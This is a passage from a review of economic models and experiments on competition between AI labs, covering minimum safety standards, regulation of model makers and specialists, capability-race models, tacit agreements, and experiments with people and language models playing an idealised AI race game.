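The laxer supplier may well be a newcomer. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) modeled competition between an established company and a newcomer. Each company trains a simple statistical model on examples, labeling some with the best-performing answer and the rest with the safest answer. The two answers often differ. Users choose whichever company's model performs better.

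Each company must keep its safety violations below some threshold to avoid damage to its reputation. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that the established company faces the stricter threshold. It has more users who might discover a problem, and some regulations and proposals place heavier duties on developers that use a lot of computing power. Because the entrant's threshold is looser, it can use more of its examples to improve performance.

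An entrant with no safety constraint needs only a finite amount of data to match the performance of an established company, even if that company has unlimited data. The established company's safety training pulls its answers away from the best-performing ones, and more data cannot remove the resulting loss in performance.

When the established company has limited data, the entrant's advantage depends on how much data that company has. If it has little, the entrant needs about as much. Beyond a certain point, each doubling of the established company's data multiplies the amount the entrant needs by only about 1.7, assuming a rate of improvement estimated for real language models. Eventually the entrant needs no additional data, however much its rival adds.

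Jagadeesan and colleagues also consider an entrant with its own safety constraint, competing against a company with unlimited data. The closer the two constraints are, the smaller the entrant's potential performance advantage. Halving that advantage multiplies the data the entrant needs by about 8, or by about 15 when the advantage is already small. Holding newcomers to the established company's standard could therefore keep many of them out. But Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that easing entry through looser limits leads to "a race to the bottom for safety".

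The argument depends on the entrant facing less pressure. That is plausible for a young lab with few users and little franchise value to lose, but a scandal could destroy a startup before it has any loyal customers. The model covers only whether the entrant can match its rival. It leaves out what happens after entry, when the entrant might fail or grow large enough to attract the same scrutiny. The entrant's advantage also shrinks as safety and performance become more closely aligned, because a lab gains little by neglecting reliability if its users count reliability as performance.

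Users in the model all want the same thing. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that users with different needs could encourage companies to specialise, which would also make entry easier. So segmentation might let a new lab enter the market without relying on weaker safety.

### Would a minimum safety standard close the gap?

A minimum safety standard sets a level of safety below which no supplier may sell. In the break-even rule, it lowers b, the harm per use at the laxer lab. If a standard reduced b from 1.5a to a, a refusal by the careful lab would help unless every refused use moved to the laxer lab. But the careful lab may also change its own safety in response, and economists disagree about whether it would raise or lower it.

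The most favourable result comes from *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen 1991). In its model, two firms compete on price, and higher quality raises their fixed costs, as safety research does for an AI lab. A standard forces the lower-quality firm to improve, which makes the two products more alike and intensifies price competition. The higher-quality firm then improves its own product to widen the gap again, even though it already met the standard. This only partly restores the gap, so buyers get better products at lower prices relative to quality. Ronnen adds that the case for a standard is stronger when high-quality products also benefit people other than the buyer, as safer AI products do.

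The lower-quality firm can also gain from a minimum standard. Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, explains that the standard commits this firm to a quality it would not otherwise have chosen, and that buyers pay for that quality. The higher-quality firm loses profit. A laxer lab might therefore welcome a modest standard while the careful lab opposes it, the reverse of what their reputations would suggest.

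Ronnen's result holds only if some people are close to not buying at all and the standard is not so high that the firms' losses outweigh the buyers' gains. In the example with valuations from 0.5 to 1.5, everybody buys, and another unit of safety adds 25/36 to the careful lab's profit whatever the laxer lab does, so a standard would raise only the laxer lab's safety.

The number of firms matters too. Pezzino describes work by Scarpa in which three firms compete on price and a standard can lower average quality. The middle firm improves its quality to distance itself from the worst one. This leaves the best firm with a closer rival and less profit from staying on top, so it lowers its quality.

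#### Standards in a segmented market

In Ronnen's model, products differ only in quality. In a segmented market, buyers also have tastes that tie them to one supplier. *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* (Garella 2003) finds that the better firm in such a market responds to a standard by lowering its quality. Garella's model is close to the two-lab model, except that one firm can improve its product more cheaply than the other. When the worse firm improves to meet the standard, it takes customers from the better firm, which then has fewer customers over whom to spread the fixed cost of quality and so spends less on it.

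In one of Garella's examples, the strength of tastes, t, is 1/3, and improving quality costs the worse firm twice as much as the better firm. Without a standard, the firms choose qualities of 0.44 and 0.11. A standard of 0.17 raises the worse firm's quality to that level, but the better firm lowers its quality to 0.42 and loses some customers. Average quality, weighted by market share, falls from 0.333 to 0.323.

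Stronger segmentation makes the standard work better. With t at 1 in the same model, the firms choose qualities of 0.36 and 0.16, and a standard of 0.20 lowers the better firm's quality only to 0.35. Average quality rises from 0.26 to 0.28. Customers with strong tastes seldom switch when the worse product improves, so the better firm loses little business and has little reason to lower its quality.

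The average may also be the wrong measure of safety. If ordinary customers do little harm with any supplier and dangerous ones choose the least constrained, most of the harm depends on the lowest safety level available. In Garella's first example, the standard raises that level by half and lowers the careful firm's quality by about 6 percent. This could be a good trade if the concern is misuse, but a poor one if it is ordinary errors that affect every user.

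A standard can matter even if both firms already exceed it. Garella shows that when buyers cannot judge a new firm's quality, a low standard assures them that the product is not terrible. In his example, the new firm gains customers and improves its product, while the established firm lowers its quality. A basic AI licence could likewise help a careful but unknown new lab.

#### When firms compete on quantity

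*Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) reaches the opposite conclusion from Ronnen about welfare, the sum of buyers' gains and firms' profits. When firms choose how much to sell and the market determines the price, a mild standard always reduces welfare. Pezzino explains that both firms lose profit, and together they lose more than buyers gain. Average quality still rises under the standard.

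Ellison notes that economists sometimes use this kind of model for firms that choose how much factory capacity to build and then always run it at full output. A lab that must order computing power years ahead and then sells all of it is in a similar position. Ronnen's assumption better fits a lab that has spare capacity and can cut its price quickly.

Valletti's calculation also leaves out harm to outsiders. Lambertini and Tampieri (2011), in *Minimum Quality Standard Under Cournot Competition and Pollution*, add pollution to the same model and find that a binding standard raises welfare if the pollution is harmful enough. In their numerical example, the standard raises the worse firm's quality by 10 percent and the better firm's by 0.2 percent, and reduces the harm from pollution by 0.7 percent.

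The comparison with AI is loose because pollution in this model depends on how much the firms sell, not on the quality of what they sell. The standard reduces harm only by slightly reducing total output. A safety standard for AI would presumably also reduce the harm from each use, which would strengthen the case for it.

All these models assume that the standard covers every supplier. If one lab operates beyond the regulator's reach, or the law exempts small developers, b stays the same for customers who use an uncovered lab. If the standard also leads the covered labs to refuse more uses, it could increase displacement.

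### Rules for model makers and for specialists

A regulator also has to decide whether to regulate the maker of a general model or the specialists that adapt it for hospitals, law firms or other segments. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule on the specialists can make the final product less safe, even though regulating them seems natural because the risks differ by segment.

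In the simplest model, the maker of the general model brings the technology to safety level x, at a cost of x². The specialist then raises it to y, at a cost of (y − x)². Customers value safety, so the product earns revenue equal to y, which the two companies share. The next table gives the results of several rules when the split is equal.

| Rule | Safety of the general model | Safety of the final product | Maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
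|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| At least 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| At least 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| At least 0.50 for the maker | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| At least 0.50 for the maker and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25, so the final product's safety is 0.5. A requirement of 0.38 makes the product less safe, even though the product already exceeds it. The maker can now stop investing in safety, knowing that the specialist must reach 0.38 by itself or leave the market. The maker loses a little revenue but saves the whole cost of its safety work. The final product's safety falls to 0.38, about a quarter lower than before.

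With this split, the backfire occurs for requirements between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the maker would lose too much revenue by stopping, and above it, the law requires more safety than the companies would have chosen without it. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split in which both companies get some revenue, some weak rule of this kind backfires. The range is wider when the maker takes a larger share.

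The last row shows why companies might ask for regulation. Both earn more than they do without a rule, and the final product is twice as safe. An informal promise could not achieve this, because once the maker had done its part, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75. A rule that binds both companies prevents that. The maker would lose money if the rule applied to it alone, so it has reason to insist that the rule also cover the specialist's work.

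These results concern safety that customers pay for, and the simple model has one maker and one specialist, with no competitors. The backfire does not occur in Tsoy's model of competing firms. But Laufer and colleagues also simulate a maker that serves three specialists in different segments, with performance as a second quality. In that simulation, a rule for specialists alone reduces safety in two of the three segments. Adding a requirement for the maker prevents those reductions and raises safety in the segment where it was lowest.

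The backfire could be worse for people outside the regulated segments. In the table, the weak rule reduces the general model's safety from 0.25 to zero. A hospital's patients still have the specialist's added protection, but customers who buy the general model directly, and specialists in unregulated segments, start from a less safe product. Rules written segment by segment could therefore turn a fairly careful lab into a laxer supplier.

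## Theory: whether divided customers slow the race to build more capable models

So far the labs have competed over products they already sell. In the capability race, a lab may expect the winner to take over every segment, including the lab's own.

### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early model of this race, and later work still builds on it. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is then safe with probability s. A disaster leaves every team with nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and losing is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

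Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ.

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − Δ.

2. Overtaking gives the second team a payoff of about s − Δ, while staying behind gives it (1 − e)s.

3. The second team therefore stays behind as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, which is the most safety the leader can afford.

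With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of at most 0.2, so a disaster is at least 80 percent likely. Halving enmity doubles that limit. More teams make the race more dangerous because the two most capable teams are usually closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead with n teams is 1/(n + 1). At an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is then at least 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

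Segmentation could reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same concept, gives a weak first-mover advantage as one reason a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster. A lab has less to fear from coming second if its hospital customers would stay after a rival won. But the prize in this model is a technology that transforms the economy, and a lab may well expect the winner to take its hospital customers too. The teams also choose their safety levels only once, so they cannot become more careful as they get closer to a dangerous system.

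### When to deploy a system that may be unsafe

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model a later stage, when two firms each have a new AI technology and must decide when to deploy it. The model has two periods, and each technology is unsafe with probability λ. A safe technology earns a profit of 1 per period for a firm that has the whole market, while an unsafe one causes a catastrophe for which the firm pays L. Deployment reveals whether the technology is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one before the second period. A firm that waits can instead run a private test, which catches an unsafe technology with probability β and never rejects a safe one. If only one firm deploys early and its technology is safe, it keeps a market share k > 1/2 after its rival enters.

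Take the case of a perfect test. Early deployment then reveals nothing that testing would not, and Choi and colleagues assume that on average it loses money in the first period. The two firms would earn most by both waiting. But a firm that deploys first gains extra market share later, and if the two periods count equally, this is worth

P × (k − 1/2)

where P is the probability that both technologies are safe. P matters because the early firm has no rival in the second period unless the other technology is safe too. When the risks are closely correlated, P is higher, because if one technology is safe the other probably is as well.

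If the gain exceeds the expected first-period loss, both firms deploy early whatever they expect the other to do. If the gain is between half the loss and the full loss, each firm deploys early only if it expects its rival to do so, because two firms that deploy together split the market and each bears half the loss. Choi and colleagues attribute early deployment in this case to fear of missing out. If the gain is below half the loss, both wait.

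For example, if each technology has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe and L is 1, the expected first-period loss is 0.10. The table gives the gain from deploying first and what the firms do.

| First mover's later market share | Unrelated risks | Identical risks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.02, both wait | 0.045, both wait |
| 70% | 0.04, both wait | 0.09, both wait or both deploy |
| 80% | 0.06, both wait or both deploy | 0.135, both deploy early |

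Segmentation could move the firms toward the top left of this table. Customers with strong tastes would wait for the lab that suits them, which would reduce the first mover's share. Labs that build different technologies for different customers would also face less similar risks. Choi and colleagues leave product differentiation out of their main model, but in an extension they let competition slightly reduce the profit per customer. The lower profit makes a race to the bottom more likely when the risk is moderate and the first-mover advantage is fairly strong, so segmentation that protected profits would help under those conditions. Elsewhere, the effects of lower profit are mixed.

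How far segmentation reduces the first-mover advantage depends on where the advantage comes from. Choi and colleagues describe three important sources. The first is user data, which is most useful for specialised tasks, so a lead among hospitals would probably do little for a lab's standing with game studios. The second is switching costs, which also tie down only the customers a lab already has. The third is that a lab with a better internal model can use it to build the next one faster, whoever its customers are. Segmentation also would not make the risks less alike if hospitals and game studios used products adapted from a few similar general models, which is how Choi and colleagues describe most advanced language systems.

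#### Waiting for a rival to go first

When tests are imperfect and risks are correlated, a firm may prefer to let its rival deploy first and learn from the result. Suppose that the technologies are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60 percent chance of being unsafe. The test catches 80 percent of unsafe technologies, and a first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. A firm's expected profit is then:

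| | Rival deploys early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm deploys early | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Firm waits | 0.16 | 0.092 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so neither deploys early. Together they earn 0.184, but they would have earned 0.20 if at least one had deployed early. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, a label that applies only to the firms' joint profit. They also show that it is best for society if neither firm deploys early, provided that a catastrophe would do society enough harm and the two periods count about equally.

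Segmentation can remove this delay. If the two risks in the example were unrelated, the firm would learn nothing about its own technology from the rival's trial. If the rival deployed early, the firm would then earn 0.22 by deploying too and 0.213 by waiting, so both might deploy. Making the labs' technologies less alike therefore reduces the danger when tests are good, but can increase it when labs would otherwise wait to learn from each other.

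Even a lab with no competitors may deploy early, because deployment can reveal dangers that a test misses. If a technology has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe and the test catches 80 percent of unsafe technologies, the lab would earn 0.35 by deploying early and 0.34 by waiting. If the test were perfect, the lab would wait whenever deploying early lost money on average.

### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

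The prize matters more in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which models firms racing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. In the model, more firms again lead to more speed and less safety, so AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

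Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that achieves it, but the firms keep racing. Dziuda explained in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

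For example, suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the winner if all goes well, but building it brings a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe worth −200 to every lab. The winner's expected payoff is 60 − 80, or −20. A lab that drops out while a rival builds AGI at the same risk can expect −80. Each lab therefore prefers winning to letting a rival win, although all would be better off if nobody built AGI.

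*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further. In its model, a catastrophe lowers every competitor's payoff equally, so its size does not affect their decisions about when to deploy and deters no one. In the invented example, too, doubling the harm from a catastrophe would still leave the winner 60 better off than the loser. The argument is much weaker if a lab can lower the total risk by slowing down, because its caution then protects it.

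Dividing customers does not change the prize in the example if AGI can serve every segment. It would slow the race only if a lab that lost could keep valuable customers.

### How much a smaller prize would slow the race

Gan (2026) quantifies this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to devote to capability research. If they go slower, safety research has more time to reduce the risk from each new level of capability. Each lab's odds of winning a commercial prize depend on how early it arrives, according to the same kind of contest formula that describes Dafoe's slope. Each lab also keeps some value regardless of who wins, unless there is a catastrophe.

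In the formula below, N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, the rate at which profits lose value with delay. A month's head start improves a lab's odds by an amount κ, and the prize makes up a share π of the industry's value. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−hazard), which nearly equals the hazard when the hazard is small. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the risk that its speed creates. The second term is the pressure to win the prize. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent and π at one half, and fits κ at 7.5 percent, so three labs require a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points for each month of delay. If one rule limited all the labs, 0.25 percentage points would be enough, because no lab would fall behind.

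The results depend on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, labs working at full speed take 18 months to go from automating AI engineering to building AI that surpasses the best human scientists, and the chance of catastrophe at that speed is 75 percent.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
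| Three labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, head start half as decisive | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Two labs | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four labs | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| One limit for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Segmentation could reduce π by turning part of the prize into value that each lab keeps no matter who wins. In the formula, halving π has the same effect as halving κ, so the race would slow as in the second row of the table. This is the strongest result in favour of the view that segmentation softens the capability race. But it depends on customers staying even when a rival has a much better general model. If they leave, π and κ hardly change.

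The size of the effect is uncertain. Gan chose κ to make the three labs spend half their computing power on capability research, so the model cannot be used to confirm that the prize drives real labs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the prize explains an average of 44 percent of the difference between racing and a common limit, instead of 65 percent. The rest comes from each lab ignoring the risk it imposes on the others, which dividing the customers would not change. Gan also leaves out the revenue labs earn from customers during the race.

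### Segmentation can support more racers

The number of labs probably depends on segmentation. In 1979, the economist Steven Salop modeled firms that can enter a market arranged around a circle, like the one in Brekke and colleagues' model of hospitals. Suppose the circle has length 1 and holds one unit of buyers, t is the strength of their tastes, and F is the fixed cost of entry.

1. With n evenly spaced labs, each charges t/n above the cost of serving a customer.

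2. Each lab serves 1/n of the buyers, so its profit before fixed costs is t/n².

3. Labs keep entering until this profit just covers F, which gives n = √(t/F).

If t/F is 9, the market supports three labs, and if tastes then become four times as strong, t/F rises to 36 and the market supports six. Stronger tastes soften price competition, but the higher margins attract new labs until profits return to zero.

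Suppose that segmentation halves the prize's share of industry value to one quarter, and that the number of labs rises from three to six. The threshold in Gan's formula then rises from 8.3 to 10.9 percentage points (1.5 + 9.4). At 10.6, four labs already put as much computing power as they can into capability research. The new labs would therefore more than cancel the benefit of the smaller prize.

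Gan's formula divides a fixed hazard among the labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, the threshold falls to about 5.4 and each lab slows down. But twice as many labs could then cause a catastrophe, and by Gan's other figures the total probability of one would still be roughly 80 percent.

This calculation applies only to entrants that build their own frontier models. A company that adapts another lab's model for dentists can enter far more cheaply, but it does not join the capability race. The cost of a frontier model is also rising. If F rises as fast as t, the number of labs stays the same. If F rises ninefold while t is unchanged, the number of labs falls from six to two. Choi and colleagues expect rising costs to reduce the number of labs that a market of a given size can support.

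#### Profits that pay for the race

Where high costs or scarce chips keep new labs out, segmentation raises existing labs' profits. In Salop's model with t/F at 36, three labs protected from entry would each earn 4F before paying the fixed cost F. Each could spend the remaining 3F on larger training runs.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on whether there are more or fewer firms than the critical number. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work alongside its capability research. A few profitable labs with separate customers might therefore reach AGI sooner and more safely, but with many labs, the same profits would make the race faster and more dangerous.

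Customers also compete with research for computing power. A chip being used to answer a hospital's questions cannot train a new model at the same time, so a surge in sales may slow a lab's research at first. The revenue can pay for more chips, but not immediately. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites one frontier lab's statement that it buys most of its computing power through multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips.

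### Slowing down without a formal agreement

A lab might slow down alone and hope that others follow. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down when a lab credibly commits to going slower. Gan finds that the response depends on the ratio of the prize to the value each lab keeps whether or not it wins. When one lab slows slightly, its rivals also slow if this ratio is above N(N − 2), which is 3 for three labs, and speed up if it is below. The ratio is exactly 3 in the main scenario and would fall to 1 if segmentation halved the prize's share of industry value. The race would then be slower overall, but if one lab slowed slightly, its rivals would speed up.

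The labs could instead rely on a tacit agreement, which each lab keeps because it expects the others to retaliate if it cheats. In 1990, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston studied such agreements between firms that compete in several markets. A firm that cheats in one market can face retaliation in all of them, which may deter it from cheating.

Suppose two labs have one tacit agreement to delay new models and another to avoid a price war over business customers. Each lab gives all future losses combined the same weight as one period's loss now.

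| Agreement | Gain from breaking it | Later loss from retaliation | Holds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay new models | 12 | 8 | No |
| Avoid a price war | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Both together | 17 | 18 | Yes |

The agreement to delay fails by itself, because a lab gains 12 by breaking it and loses only 8. When the labs also compete for business customers, they can threaten to respond with a price war as well. A lab that broke both agreements would then lose more than it gained, because the loss from a price war exceeds the gain from undercutting by enough to cover the shortfall of 4. If one lab serves only businesses and the other only consumers, they can't threaten a price war, and the agreement to delay fails.

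Competing in several of the same markets does not always help firms keep to an agreement. Bernheim and Whinston showed that it makes no difference when the firms and the markets are identical and costs rise in proportion to output. A firm can then cheat in every market at once, so its gains grow as fast as the punishment. Contact helps when the markets or firms differ, for example because one market has fewer firms or reveals cheating sooner. Contact can also help firms keep prices high, so any delay it supports might come with higher prices for customers.

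Labs in separate segments may still be able to punish each other by entering each other's segments. Bernheim and Whinston found that firms with advantages in different markets can each stay in their own while making this threat. A lab with a general model could make the threat credible if it could adapt the model quickly for a rival's customers, but not if regulation, private data or long contracts protected the rival's segment. The extra labs that segmentation might support would also make agreements harder to keep. In the textbook case of equal firms selling the same product, two firms can sustain a high price only if each values next period's profit at 50 percent or more of today's. With six firms, the minimum rises to 83 percent.

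#### The threat of a renewed race

Labs can also retaliate within the capability race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each develop capability at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed g. When capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. If labs serve different customers, β should be small, because one lab's progress takes few sales from the other.

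Take the simplest case, in which the risk is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. Firms that start level at the safety threshold can keep pace with it only if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Racing from the start also remains a possible outcome until λ exceeds (1 − g)α. Between these two values, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. If α is 2, g is 0.5 and β is 1, the firms can hold back once the risk reaches 0.5. If segmentation cuts β to 0.5, the risk must reach 0.75 before they can hold back.

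Segmentation makes restraint harder to sustain in this model. Each firm holds back because it expects that racing would lead the other to race too. When the firms take fewer customers from each other, a race is more profitable for both, so the threat of one is a weaker deterrent. This model has no single prize for arriving first, so it omits the main way segmentation slows the labs in Gan's model.

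Restraint is harder still when firms see each other's progress only once a new model is deployed, a case Fudenberg and Koh also consider. A firm that breaks the understanding can then build up a lead before its rival responds. With the values above, a risk of 0.8 and a discount rate of 3, the firms can hold back with a delay of up to 0.35 units of time when β is 1, but only up to 0.10 when β is 0.5. One unit is the time a firm at full speed takes to add one unit of capability. If the risk is 1 or more, the firms can hold back for any delay and any value of β.

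## Experiments: how people behave when a rival cuts corners

In models of the capability race, labs make the choice that benefits them most. The people who run real labs might instead copy a rival, take more risks when they fall behind, or refuse to cut corners at all. Experiments can reveal such reactions. The main experiments vary the size of a risk, the presence of competition, or the chance that somebody else will step in. They do not vary whether competitors serve the same customers, so they provide only indirect evidence about segmentation.

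### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired online volunteers, each playing a company in a technological race. Each round, the two players choose at the same time between a Safe move, which takes them 1 step forward, and an Unsafe move, which takes them 1.5. An Unsafe move also earns slightly more in that round, whatever the rival does. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie get 50 each.

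Unsafe moves carry a risk only for a player who wins or ties. That player may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rises in proportion to the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The table gives a player's expected points in a nine-round race, which is the average length under these rules. It also shows how often participants played Unsafe after the first round.

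| Maximum risk | Both always play Safe | Both always play Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who always plays Safe | Participants' Unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, a single Unsafe move against a careful rival raises a player's expected points from 59 to 99, because a lead of half a step is enough to win the whole prize. But if both players always play Unsafe, they tie and probably lose everything.

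Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data, and neither held. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected each player's choice among six gambles, made before the race, to predict how often that player played Unsafe.

The 10 percent group joined the experiment later, and its members played Unsafe somewhat more often. However, 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference between the groups is no longer statistically clear once the analysis allows for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

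#### Reacting to a rival

After these results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people answered Unsafe moves with Unsafe moves. For a player who had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of playing Unsafe next by about 1.8, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

When both players had just played Safe, being behind also seemed to make a player more likely to play Unsafe. The odds for a player one step behind were about 1.3 times those for a player who was level, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. This finding gave the paper its title, but the evidence for it is thin. It is only just statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses,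 with players who are ahead slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

Both patterns are weaker in the statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered. That model accounts for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe play throughout, and in it neither the rival's last move nor the player's position is quite statistically significant. The experiment also did not assign moves or positions at random, so these patterns may not show what caused the players' choices.

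Copying a rival can be a sensible strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players imitate whatever strategy has earned the most. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, the most successful strategy is to start Safe and then copy the rival's last move. Two players who do this stay Safe for the whole race, but if one starts Unsafe, they keep copying each other's Unsafe moves. The model fits the participants' behaviour best when it includes a lot of randomness.

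If people do take more risks when they are behind, segmentation might help by making labs feel behind less often. A lab that sells to hospitals could compare itself with other suppliers of hospitals and ignore a rival's lead in games. This would work only if the lab judged itself by its own segment rather than by who has the best general model. Segmentation would do less to stop labs from copying each other's shortcuts, since a lab can see that a rival has shortened its safety tests even if they serve different customers.

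The experiment cannot settle either point, because every participant had one rival and competed for the same prize. The harm also fell only on the player who took the risk, which resembles a lab losing its own franchise value but not harm to outsiders. People might behave differently when a bystander would suffer.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (August 2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven AI language models play the race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were fairly cautious, at 22 and 33 percent, and GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, at 54 percent.

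Players with similar averages can behave differently. When Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven. GPT-5-nano followed one of three mostly Safe patterns 95 percent of the time, and every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two patterns.

The rival's last move best predicted the next choice for people and Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap between the players best predicted it for GPT-5-nano. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10 percent and in almost none when it was 90 percent, whereas people's choices barely changed with the risk.

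Instructions also had a large effect. In the models Pham and colleagues tested this way, describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very unwilling, raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points.

Pham and colleagues also varied the number of players, which stayed fixed in the experiment with people. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model played Unsafe steadily more often as players were added. But adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these results don't isolate the effect of stronger competition.

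These results are weak evidence about how labs would behave, partly because the models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in another, fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Still, under the same incentives, some models played very cautiously and others very recklessly. Race pressure may therefore matter less than who makes the decisions and what they have been told to value.

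### Does competition itself make people behave worse?

Other experiments do compare people who compete or trade with people who do not. In the best known, *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), participants chose between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the researchers bought and cared for the ones participants saved.

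In one experiment, some participants decided alone whether to take €10 and let a mouse die. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reports that 45.9 percent took the €10 when deciding alone, while 75.9 percent were willing to let the mouse die for that amount in a market.

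Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values, but others dispute this. Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, called the claim unfounded and argued that the results should be read the opposite way. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, pointed out that people deciding alone chose once, while sellers bargained ten times, and Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each seller was willing to take. A seller with a 10 percent chance of giving in each round would have a 65 percent chance of giving in at least once in ten rounds.

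Bartling and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Zurich, replacing the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. Participants faced the choice either alone or in a market, and either once or ten times. The original difference appeared again, but the researchers attributed it to repetition rather than the market.

Ziegler and colleagues also gave participants the same number of rounds whether they decided alone or in a market, and still found an effect. Participants could earn money by cancelling a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. Over four rounds, 59 percent of those deciding alone cancelled at least one donation for €1.50 or less, compared with 89 percent of those in a market. Whether markets have an effect of their own therefore seems to depend on the experiment's design.

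#### Forty-five versions of one experiment

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) measured how much results depend on an experiment's design. They had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the designs. In one design, participants earned £0.10 for each puzzle they reported solving and could lie about the number. In the competitive version, anyone who reported more than a randomly chosen opponent earned an extra £0.70. In another design, participants competed for a £10 prize, then decided how much of a separate £0.50 to give to charity.

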